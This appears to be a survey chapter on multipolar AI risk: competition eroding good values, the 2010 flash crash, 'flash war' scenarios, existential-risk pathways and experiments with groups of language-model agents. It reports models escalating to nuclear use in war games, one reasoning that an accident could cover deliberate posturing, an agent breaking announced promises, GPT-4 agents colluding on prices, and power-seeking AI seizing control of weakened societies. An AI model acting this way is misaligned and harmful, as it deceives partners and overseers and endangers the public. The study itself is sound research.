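A rival that values only growth is the hardest to copy. An AI that wants to make paperclips has a reason to conserve galaxies, because it needs them as raw material. But an agent that values only growth might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Agents that want to use the galaxies can't copy this strategy without destroying what they are competing for.

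This is an extreme case, and perhaps nobody will ever build such an agent. Some possible set of values probably has an advantage over one's own, so the existence of a theoretical rival proves little. But milder versions could emerge gradually without anyone designing them. If agents that value power for its own sake tend to gain a little more of it, competition will favour them.

Moral constraints also limit copying. Honest agents can't copy a fraudulent strategy, and agents that want to prevent suffering can't copy one that depends on causing it. Christiano thinks strong scruples about how to acquire resources would probably make the assumption false, unless the majority could agree to suppress anyone unscrupulous. He expects most human short-term preferences to be compatible with gathering resources and self-defence, but isn't confident of this.

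Humans are also fragile. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release a plague, and people may have no equivalent threat, although the AI depends on complicated infrastructure. If an AI does whatever its owner wants, a rival can attack it by changing the owner's mind. People could isolate themselves physically, or even go into cold storage until the danger had passed. But few would want to live like that, or to cut off contact with one another to avoid manipulation.

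Even a tiny group can gain from threats. Suppose 1 per cent of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they receive half of it. The other 99 per cent can't benefit from making the same threat. Christiano is unsure how serious this is, but can imagine it being a big problem.

Some agents may not care whether their successors share their values. An agent that does care has to test each new design before giving it power, while an indifferent one can skip the tests and redesign itself faster. As a rough parallel, some colonies broke away from the countries that founded them but still spread those countries' influence.

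AI systems might be able to keep their values stable with little difficulty. Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that AI systems need not age or die, that they could use digital error correction to preserve complex goals, and that someone could reset them if their goals drifted. Stability would be harder to maintain if each generation had a very different design from the last. An agent that changed too freely would leave few successors resembling it, so competition might favour a moderate amount of stability.

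Finally, people care about more than the distant future. If the AI spent all of its 1 per cent on long-run influence and humans spent only a tenth of their 99 per cent, the AI's share of the influence would be 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9 per cent. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that a majority might partly offset, for instance by taxing those who save. Wei Dai objected that even a one-time loss could take away much of the universe's potential value.

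Christiano considered eleven ways the assumption could fail and concluded that it "isn't really true" but is close enough to be useful. A majority can also stop a harmful minority instead of copying it.

### What a small advantage adds up to

A repeated advantage is much more dangerous than a one-time gain. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, and in every period one group's resources grow by a factor 1 per cent larger than the other's. After 100 periods, the faster group has 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 times as much as the slower group, or about 73 per cent of the total. After 500 periods, the slower group has less than 1 per cent. If the faster group had gained 1 per cent only once, it would have just 50.2 per cent of the total.

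This assumes that the advantage never shrinks, that there is always room to grow, and that the slower group never copies the faster one, taxes it or joins others against it. The slower group may still grow much richer in absolute terms, like the investor in Christiano's reply to Critch who spends more on people.

The number of periods matters as much as the size of the advantage. If the two groups had claimed everything within reach after 100 periods and could defend what they held, the slower group would keep its 27 per cent permanently. Good values might then survive with a substantial share of the universe, even though that share had been shrinking until then.

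### Competing now and spending later

A civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives could make the handicap far smaller than 1 per cent by waiting. It could expand as fast as a rival that cares only about growth, then begin creating those lives once there was nowhere left to expand. Assadi traces this reply to Carl Shulman.

The probes would already carry huge amounts of information for navigation and construction, so instructions about what to do at the end would add very little. If those instructions slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, the patient civilisation would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year over a journey of 10 billion light years. Random delays, such as collisions with dust, would matter more.

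Even this handicap would eventually be decisive in an endless universe, but the expansion of our universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race has to end. Near the end, few places are left to reach, so burning resources for speed becomes pointless. Patient settlers could conserve the last galaxies they claimed, and many of the earlier ones too.

The settlers would have to keep their values through the journey and be able to defend what they claimed. If distant regions were harder to defend than Millidge expects, patient settlers might have to spend their resources on weapons indefinitely. They would also need the self-control to put off consumption for an extremely long time, and Assadi is uncertain whether people would do this.

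Patience also doesn't help with values about how to behave during the race. Someone who objects to lying can't put off being honest for ten billion years until the galaxies are settled, the way someone else could put off creating art. So the reply works best for people who care mainly about final outcomes.

### Three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future

Assadi calls a future an "evolutionary future" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of agriculture is a possible precedent. Farming feeds more people from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farmers could outnumber foragers and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, foragers had to move away, take up farming or die. Early farmers had worse diets and more disease than foragers, so most people would probably have rejected the change, but nobody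 could decide for humanity.

Competition seems weaker today, and many countries keep practices that put them at an economic disadvantage. Assadi gives two reasons why this may not last. Most people now live well above subsistence, but a growing population could use up the surplus once wealth reached its limits. Technology also changes so quickly that selection has little time to favour the practices best suited to it, but it could have enough time if technology stopped improving.

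A world government is one of three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future. It could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but lead to a future few people want. It would have to last, however, because a government that collapsed after a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the time that the Earth remains habitable.

Strong coordination between independent powers could achieve the same result without a world government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting licences and dividing the waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting positions, moved along one spot each day, and enforced the system themselves. States might back their promises with money held by a third party, or jointly build robots to enforce a treaty.

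Joint engineering has its own dangers. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write nuclear warhead-checking software that would look honest to expert readers but secretly help one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. A state could use such a trick to claim credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary, because each group could ignore its competitors and live as it wished. Foragers on remote islands such as the Andamans had this kind of protection until farmers had ships that could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe may provide it again by isolating groups of galaxies from one another.

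If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these conditions, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Someone who put these at 70, 60 and 50 per cent would have to accept at least a 21 per cent chance of an evolutionary future, if humanity first avoided extinction and an AI takeover. To get the figure below 1 per cent, they could give each condition an 80 per cent chance of holding even if the others failed, since 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. Great confidence in just one condition would also be enough. Assadi uses the formula to argue that dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence, but doesn't defend particular numbers.

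The formula relies on the premise that competition always wins when nothing stops it, but a slight competitive disadvantage may not matter before the universe is full. The formula also gives the chance that nobody will choose the future, not the chance that the future will be bad. Assadi leaves open how good an evolutionary future would be.

### Whether competition can favour good values

Millidge, who sees advantages in a world of many AIs, points out that human values evolved under harsh competition. People who cooperate can defeat those who fight alone. Affection helps friends support each other through hard times, curiosity leads people to discover useful things, and anger makes them punish cheats. AIs under similar pressure might develop similar traits because those traits are useful.

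Competition need not make everything alike. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet they are very diverse. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. A single ruthless type of AI might lose its advantage in the same way.

Millidge also describes the conditions that make cooperation worthwhile. Agents need roughly equal power, and they need to gain from dealing with one another, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. It must also be too hard for them to calculate exactly when cheating would benefit them, so that they rely on general rules such as "don't steal". AIs might communicate, remember and monitor one another much better than people do, which would favour cooperation. But a very powerful AI might not need weaker partners, and one that could predict the consequences of every betrayal might cooperate without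 valuing cooperation.

The argument is convincing about kindness between partners who are useful to each other, but it gives much less reason for hope about those with nothing to trade, who could include humans. Competition in nature has produced affection, but it has also produced parasites and a great deal of suffering.

It is also unclear whether competition would preserve conscious experience. Agents that value only growth would need great intelligence to build spacecraft and outwit their rivals. If any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious, their world would be full of experience, though not necessarily pleasant. But if intelligent minds can work without consciousness, and consciousness uses energy, competition might remove it. Bostrom has raised this possibility for digital minds that compete for work.

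### The price of suppressing competition

If bad values have a lasting advantage, people who want good ones to survive may have to restrict competition. They could forbid anyone to create agents that value only growth, or they could limit weapons, reproduction and the settlement of space. Banning only the creation of such agents would interfere least with everyone else. But enforcing that ban could require close surveillance, because other agents, including the enforcers, might gradually come to value growth for its own sake.

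A government with that much power could become a tyranny with no rivals or better-run neighbours to correct it, as Bostrom feared of a bad singleton. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that stagnation could help such a regime survive, because its rulers would find it easier to forbid all change than to work out which changes threatened them. Hanson also suggested that a world government might decay with age, as companies and software do.

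The choice between a world government and open competition depends on how much of what people value would survive competition. Let the best achievable future be worth 1 and a future of open competition be worth c. Suppose a world government would achieve the best future unless it became a tyranny, which has probability t and produces a future worth 0. A world government is then the better choice if 1 − t > c. If competition would destroy most of what people value, so that c = 0.2, a world government is better as long as the risk of tyranny is below 80 per cent. If patient agents could preserve most of it, so that c = 0.9, the risk must be below 10 per cent. If tyranny would be as bad as the best future is good, these limits fall to 40 and 5 per cent.

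Nobody can estimate c or t with any confidence, but comparing them shows why a weak case for value erosion can't justify a powerful world government. Assadi suggests that coordination between independent powers may be more promising, since it carries less risk of tyranny. But Assadi suspects that deliberate efforts might achieve little, because the more competition drives history, the less anyone's decisions can change its course. If Hanson is right about the frontier, such efforts would be most likely to succeed before settlers leave the solar system, while common rules can still reach everyone.

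## Fast escalation and spreading failures among connected systems

AI systems that react to one another could cause a disaster in minutes, whereas competition might take millions of years to wear away good values. This could happen without anyone choosing it, unlike a war that follows a failed bargain. Each system could do what it was built to do, but its actions could set off responses from the others and the situation could escalate before people understand it. Automated trading has already produced a small example.

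### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about 36 minutes. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated, and their staff released findings that September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists those findings, and *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official timeline at length.

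The trouble began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Prices had been unusually volatile that day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program set to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

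This rule could speed up the selling just when the market was least able to absorb it. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If other programs then traded rapidly and volume rose to 100,000, the program would try to sell 9,000, even if prices were collapsing.

At first there were enough buyers. They included high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, and investors who wanted to keep the contracts. Others bought E-minis and immediately sold shares in the same companies, which spread the selling to the stock market. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that the short-term traders' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, whereas the program sold about 35,000 in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 p.m., standing orders to buy had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number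 at the start of the day.

At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had designed it to trigger when a chain of sell orders was about to push the price down too far. During the pause, traders could still place, change or cancel orders. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction, and prices steadied and soon began to rise.

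The pause covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling. Between 2.40 and 3.00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2.40. Many of these trades came from ordinary investors who had told their brokers to sell if a price fell below a set level. By 3.08 most prices were back to normal.

SIFMA (2020), a trade association for the American securities industry, describes the rules that followed. In November 2010 the SEC banned "stub quotes", placeholder prices as low as a penny or as high as $100,000 that dealers entered without expecting to trade at them. It also introduced a mechanism that prevents shares from trading outside a set price band.

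The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) cites the crash as a precedent for what AI agents might do to one another. It attributes the crash partly to escalating interactions between high-frequency trading algorithms, and puts the cost at about $1 trillion. Most prices recovered within the hour, so that figure overstates the lasting damage. The high-frequency traders' role is also less clear than SIPRI's account suggests. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between price changes and these traders' buying and selling was the same during the crash as on the three days before. The market could fail without their programs malfunctioning, as long as they traded as usual while one very large seller ignored the price.

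### Tight coupling

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow called systems like this tightly coupled, meaning that a change in one part quickly affects others, with little slack or time for anyone to step in. He argued that if such a system is also so complex that its parts interact in unexpected ways, serious accidents will eventually happen, however careful its operators are. The five-second pause worked by briefly loosening the coupling between one trade and the next.

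AI agents could create tight coupling in many other places. SIPRI imagines two states that use agents for cyberattack and cyberdefence. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks get it further into the other state's network, and the defending agent learns that striking back protects the network better than passive defence. The exchange escalates until it causes physical damage. Developers already build "circuit breakers" that call in a human when an agent crosses a threshold. But SIPRI points out that developers mostly test and monitor their own agents, and that no framework requires them to find out how agents from different companies interact.

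### The flash war

A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, but nobody can halt two hostile armies that way. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a "flash war" between two countries that use AI to monitor each other's weapons, each hoping to deter an attack. In the first version, both countries set their systems to respond to any perceived attack by automatically annihilating the enemy and its allies. One system malfunctions and triggers a war that kills everyone.

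In the second version, people read the system's warnings and decide whether to fire, but they have public orders to retaliate with full force if it reports an attack. The system malfunctions and gives one of the teams a false warning, and everyone dies as before. Keeping a human in charge of the final step makes no difference here because the human isn't allowed to question the warning.

A country might give such orders because an enemy could gamble that officers who were free to hesitate would do so. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. Throwing away the steering wheel in a game of Chicken follows the same logic, but an automated system may also act in a way nobody intended.

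Critch blames mutual deterrence as well as the malfunction, since a false alarm is fatal only if the response to it is annihilation. Suppose two countries' systems each have a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, and every false alarm leads to war. The chance of war within 50 years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Sensors that gave a tenth as many false alarms would reduce it to about 10 per cent. Officers who recognised nine out of ten false alarms and held fire would reduce it by the same amount, and the two measures together would reduce it to about 1 per cent. Anyone who treated the war purely as a technical accident would look only for better sensors.

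The calculation leaves out the attacks that deterrence prevents. A country that promised a slower or milder response would run less risk from false alarms but perhaps more from a deliberate first strike, and Critch doesn't say in his story which risk is greater. The story is a better argument against automatic, total retaliation than against deterrence in general.

Critch connects the flash war with "structural risk", a concept from Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. A structural risk comes from the situation people and machines are in. In the flash war, that situation is deep distrust with no way to de-escalate. Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguished structural risk from misuse, where somebody intends harm, and from accidents, where a system fails. These categories can overlap, so the same war can be both an accident and the result of a dangerous structure.

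A slower war would give peacemakers more time, but Critch doesn't think it would necessarily be safe. The two sides might reluctantly build ever deadlier robots to hunt each other's citizens until nobody was left.

### War games with language models

Defence ministries and intelligence agencies are exploring the use of AI to help make decisions in a crisis, so it matters whether AI models would recommend restraint. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on the framing of the scenario. Both studies used models that are now long out of date.

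In Payne's study, published in February 2026, three more recent models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and announced what they intended to do. They then chose their actions at the same time, and these could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

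| Model | Nuclear alerts or demonstrations | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The table shows how often each model reached at least the given level. Each model took part 14 times, counting its game against itself twice, so 7 per cent is a single case. Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95 per cent of games, but this figure does not measure how often they used the weapons.

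No model ever chose any of the eight options ranging from a minimal concession to surrender, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of all choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

Payne's simulation also included accidents, in which a model's chosen action was occasionally replaced with a more violent one. Only the side responsible knew that this was a mistake. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games, and some models tried to take advantage of them. Claude once reasoned that its accidental escalation could provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. Accidents also caused two of the three all-out wars, while Gemini started the third on purpose. In the two accidental wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and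 an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the simulation raised both to the maximum. As in the flash war, the accidents were so destructive because the crises were already extremely dangerous.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one game out of six and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won three quarters of the games. In one of these, it showed restraint for 18 turns, and on the last turn Gemini predicted that it would stick to conventional forces. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign instead. Gemini's prediction was consistent with GPT-5.2's record, but that record was a poor guide to what it would do at the deadline.

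There are several reasons not to treat these figures as forecasts. Payne's study had no human players, so nobody knows how often people would have used nuclear weapons in the same game. He instead compared the models with historical leaders, who knew that the deaths would be real. Some scenarios also encouraged aggression. One, for instance, included a warning to a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Only some scenarios had deadlines, and other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour. The game also waited for both sides to finish thinking, so it tested the models' judgement but not the danger of machine speed.

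A simulation can still reveal weaknesses that developers would want to know about before giving a model any influence over weapons. A tester who had seen GPT-5.2 play only games without deadlines would have called it cautious, perhaps too cautious. The results are also evidence against the assumption that models trained to be helpful and harmless will back down when a conflict gets dangerous. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently, but they too could act unexpectedly in conditions that haven't been tested.

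### From a large accident to a lasting catastrophe

Even a terrible accident may not change the long-run future. Philosophers use the term "existential catastrophe" for an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, such as extinction, a collapse with no recovery or a permanent dictatorship. A flash war that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, but a market crash or a week without electricity would be one only if it led to something much worse.

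Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, distinguish sudden harms, such as a blackout caused by a mistake in an AI-run power grid, from slow ones, such as the growing polarisation they attribute partly to social media algorithms. The two may be most dangerous together. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risks, in which a very powerful AI causes an abrupt disaster, with "accumulative" risks, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

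Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, in which no single AI system is powerful enough to threaten humanity. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of earlier jobs, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and hackers control large numbers of insecure household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets collapse and riots break out. People no longer believe official information, so governments struggle to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

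A simple model shows how gradual weakening could end in sudden collapse. Suppose each failure causes m further failures on average. If m is below 1, a single failure leads to an average total of 1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m) failures. The total is 2 if m is 0.5, 10 if m is 0.9 and 100 if m is 0.99. If m is 1 or above, the expected total has no limit. A society could therefore become much more fragile while most disturbances still died out, and people might not notice until a large one kept spreading.

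The value of m isn't fixed, because people respond to failures by disconnecting damaged systems, sending help and changing the rules, as regulators did after the flash crash. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that AI could weaken this response. Unemployment and inequality may cause unrest that leaves governments less able to act. Frequent cyberattacks or biological attacks could use up resources needed for other emergencies, as Covid left British health services with little spare capacity at its peaks. Rich people with private hospitals and gated communities may feel little urgency, and disinformation makes it harder for others to agree on what is wrong.

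Bales's argument doesn't require superintelligence. It starts from a world where several powers remain, change is slow enough for people to follow and no AI has an insatiable goal. But Bales deliberately focuses on what could go wrong and sets aside, for instance, the possibility that AI will help cyberdefence more than cyberattack. Bales also acknowledges that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms.

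Kasirzadeh considers the objection that societies usually recover, and accepts that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. But Kasirzadeh argues that today's world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one region can quickly reach all the others, as Covid did. This is a good reason to expect disruption to spread but a weaker reason to expect it to last, since the pandemic overwhelmed hospitals and supply chains around the world without causing civilisation to collapse. Still, when earlier societies fell, there were usually others left to trade with the survivors or resettle the land, and a collapse that struck everywhere at once would leave no one to do this.

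Bales suggests a more convincing route to permanent damage, in which society recovers under the wrong rulers. A government or company with the best AI could use the disorder to take control and then keep it with automated surveillance and armies. Weakened institutions might hand most decisions to AI systems and be unable to take them back. A power-seeking AI that would fail to overthrow a healthy society might also succeed against a divided one. In each case, electricity and markets could be restored, but people would have lost the ability to choose a better future.

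Bales calls these routes speculative and claims only that they are plausible enough to deserve study. The argument has three steps: AI causes several kinds of harm, the harms make each other much worse, and the result is an existential catastrophe. If someone gave the first step a probability of 90 per cent, the second 50 per cent given the first, and the third 2 per cent given both, the overall chance would be 0.9 per cent. If the third figure were 20 per cent, the overall chance would be 9 per cent. Past recoveries are a reason to keep the third figure low, but the rulers of those societies still needed their people in order to rebuild.

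## What experiments with groups of AI agents have found

Researchers can already test some of these mechanisms on a small scale by putting groups of AI agents into simulated fisheries, markets and programming teams. Most of the agents are language models, which read a description of their situation and reply with an action. The experiments usually last a few to a few hundred rounds, and their outcomes have no real consequences.

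### Sharing a limited resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that many later studies have adapted. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. The agents can take 10 tons each every month indefinitely, because the 50 tons they leave grow back to 100. If they take 12 tons each, 40 tons remain after the first month's fishing and 20 after the second. Those 20 tons grow back to only 40, which is less than the 60 tons the agents would need to repeat their catch in the third month.

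Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, all now long out of date, in this game and two others with the same mathematics. Copies of one model played all five parts. GPT-4o did best, but it kept the resource going for a full year in only 53 per cent of runs, and most models never did. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21 per cent. When a selfish newcomer joined an established group, GPT-4o's success rate fell to 33 per cent.

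Some newer models do better, at least among equals. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) had four agents share a similar resource for 12 rounds. Five of the six models in the main comparison, including GPT-5, preserved it in every run. But Borah's game penalises greed more than GovSim does, because each agent also earns a quarter of whatever the group leaves behind. An agent that takes one more unit gains 1 point directly but loses 0.75 from its share of the remainder, for an immediate profit of only 0.25.

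Borah then made one agent a "king", who saw what the others had taken and could take everything that was left. Under a king, GPT-4o was the only model that still preserved the resource in every run. GPT-5 never did, and its groups lasted less than four rounds on average. A model's restraint among equals poorly predicted its behaviour with power over others, which matters for any multipolar world where the balance of power might shift.

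In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) studied groups of five agents that shared a lake. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round to survive. The agents could write laws as short computer programs, preview their effects and vote on them. Rehm ran each version of the experiment 40 times with eight models. When fish were plentiful, lawmaking raised the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving from 52.5 to 75 per cent, but this increase could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons in the study.

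In the harshest version, the lake could eventually supply only 28 units a round, enough for four agents. Lawmaking hardly helped, and only one group in 40 avoided starvation. The agents often proposed expelling a member but almost always voted the proposal down. Across all versions, only 1.6 per cent of the expulsion laws passed when the preview named the agent to be expelled. Rehm also put variants of a single law to repeated votes. Agents approved it 8 per cent of the time if it would expel a named agent at once, and 55 per cent of the time if the expulsion would come later.

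A shared reserve of 100 units made the problem much easier, and 10 of the 40 groups then survived with all five members. Extra reasoning time raised the success rate by the same amount, but only because the agents became more willing to expel one another. Groups with the same survival rate can therefore treat their members very differently.

### Whether agents respond to incentives

The games in earlier sections assume that players change their behaviour when the payoffs change. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether five current AI models do this, using 3,950 games. In each game, six players start with 40 units each and can contribute up to 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, players keep what they have left; otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability p.

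If each player pays an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each can expect to keep 40(1 − p), where p is the risk. That is 36 units at a risk of 10 per cent, so the group does better by not paying, but only 4 at 90 per cent, so the group should pay. The two choices are equally good at a risk of 50 per cent.

Four of the five models paid roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four also paid when there was no risk and the money was wasted. Several models could identify which choice would earn more at a given risk, but this barely affected what they paid. The instructions said the group "must" reach the target, but replacing this with neutral wording changed little. When Huynh and colleagues told the models that only their own payoff mattered, most paid less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and its full share at high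 risk.

This habit looks like cooperation and often has the same effect, but it leaves no margin for error in mixed groups. If five agents contribute exactly their share and the sixth stops in the last round, the pool falls short and everyone may lose everything. Copies of one model that cooperate with each other may also be following a rule that happens to suit the game, so their success is weak evidence of how they would treat a different partner.

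It isn't clear whether better reasoning will make agents more cooperative. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models tend to free-ride on others' contributions to a public good. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and predicts that better reasoning will push agents towards whatever the stated incentives reward, which could be cooperation or betrayal. But incentives don't explain everything. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that more capable models sometimes helped their partners less, even when helping was free and their instructions told them to cooperate. Small rewards for helping were enough to fix this in models that understood the task.

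Developers can try to train cooperation directly by rewarding a model for how well its whole group does. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a model trained this way and tracks how a small version of it behaved in games that were not part of the training. In a public goods game without punishment, agents gave 81 per cent of their money after 100 training steps, 31 per cent after 150 and about half after 200, no more than they gave after 50. In another test, agents could keep their resources, give them to their own team or put them into a pool that benefited all eight agents, and the pool never received more than 1 per cent.

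Details that should hardly matter can also change the outcome. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), agents built on Llama 4 Scout cooperated almost every time in one game, no matter how many past rounds they could see. In another game, their cooperation rate swung between zero and 100 per cent as the number of rounds they could see changed.

Agents' promises are unreliable too. In one game from *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it would catch no fish and then took five, reasoning that the lake could sustain this because the others had caught none. In another game, it said it would catch two and took none, to protect the lake. Agents don't always break promises for selfish reasons, but a partner relying on either announcement would have planned for the wrong catch.

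### When users copy the highest earners

If competition erodes good values, selfish agents should spread at the expense of agents that serve the group. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated a version of this in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They told three models to be either selfish or public-spirited, then had them write strategies for three games and turn those strategies into code. 512 simulated users each chose a model and one of the two attitudes, played in groups, and tended to copy users who had earned more.

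After 2,000 generations of copying, the results depended heavily on group size. The table shows the population's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible (0 per cent) to the best possible (100 per cent).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a public good | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

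In groups of 64, between 81 and 91 per cent of users ended up with selfish agents, partly because players get back less of what they contribute in a larger group. In the public goods game, each contribution is doubled and divided equally among the group. A player who contributes 1 unit gets back 2/4 = 0.5 in a group of four, but only 2/64 ≈ 0.03 in a group of 64, so the loss from contributing nearly doubles. A small group may also consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and its members then do so well that others copy them.

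Willis and colleagues built selfishness into their simulation, so it shows what happens if some users ask for selfish agents and others notice that those agents earn more. It doesn't show that models become selfish on their own. The agents were also anonymous and could not communicate, build reputations or punish anyone, which are the usual ways to sustain cooperation in a large group. The exact results depended on how strongly users favoured high earners.

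Huynh and colleagues got a more hopeful result when they enlarged the population but kept the groups at six. Within any group, whoever pays least earns most, whether or not the group avoids disaster. If the whole population is a single group, copying therefore favours the model that pays least, and the group fails more often. When the risk was moderate or high in a population of 30 that mixed at random, copying favoured a model that paid exactly its share. An agent in the larger population can gain by belonging to groups that avoid disaster, even if it earns slightly less than its partners.

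Both simulations suggest that competition erodes cooperation when agents succeed by beating their immediate neighbours, but not necessarily when they succeed by belonging to successful groups. Hanson's race for unclaimed stars would be closer to the first case.

### Conventions that no one chose

Groups of agents can also develop shared habits without anyone planning them. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) paired agents at random and asked each to pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five games and did not know it belonged to a larger group. Even so, groups of 24 agreed on a single letter within about 15 rounds for three of the four models tested, while the oldest model took longer. Groups of up to 200 also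 reached agreement.

Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference. In one test with only the letters Q and M, agents built on Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first game, which is indistinguishable from chance. By the third game, the figure was 56 per cent, and groups then tended to settle on M.

The bias came from how agents reacted to failure. Agents that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M in 85 per cent of cases, while agents that had played Q and then M, and also failed both times, went back to Q in only 45 per cent. Testing agents one at a time, before they had any history, would not have revealed the bias.

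Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the losing letter. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent can overturn a convention. Among the AI agents, the threshold ranged from 2 per cent, or one agent in 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. Someone who controlled a few agents might therefore be able to change a whole network's conventions, but not reliably.

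These results are more relevant to miscoordination than to conflict, because no one has a stake in which letter becomes the convention. Conventions about prices or safety rules would create winners and losers with reasons to resist a change. All the agents in a group were also copies of one model, and the models are now old.

### Price collusion

Markets provide the most developed evidence of cooperation that harms outsiders. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied pricing programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a while before both gradually returned to high ones. But such programs need long and costly training, so some economists doubted that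 they would collude in practice.

Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave two GPT-4 agents competing products to sell for 300 rounds. The researchers instructed the agents to maximise long-run profit but did not mention collusion or reveal that the competitor was also an AI. Across 42 runs, the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues later found the same pattern with GPT-5.2.

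Small changes in the instructions had large effects. Agents reminded not to undermine profitability earned combined profits close to those of a monopoly. Agents told that lower prices usually increase sales charged less, though still more than the competitive level. To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues replaced some agents' written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Those agents then charged substantially more.

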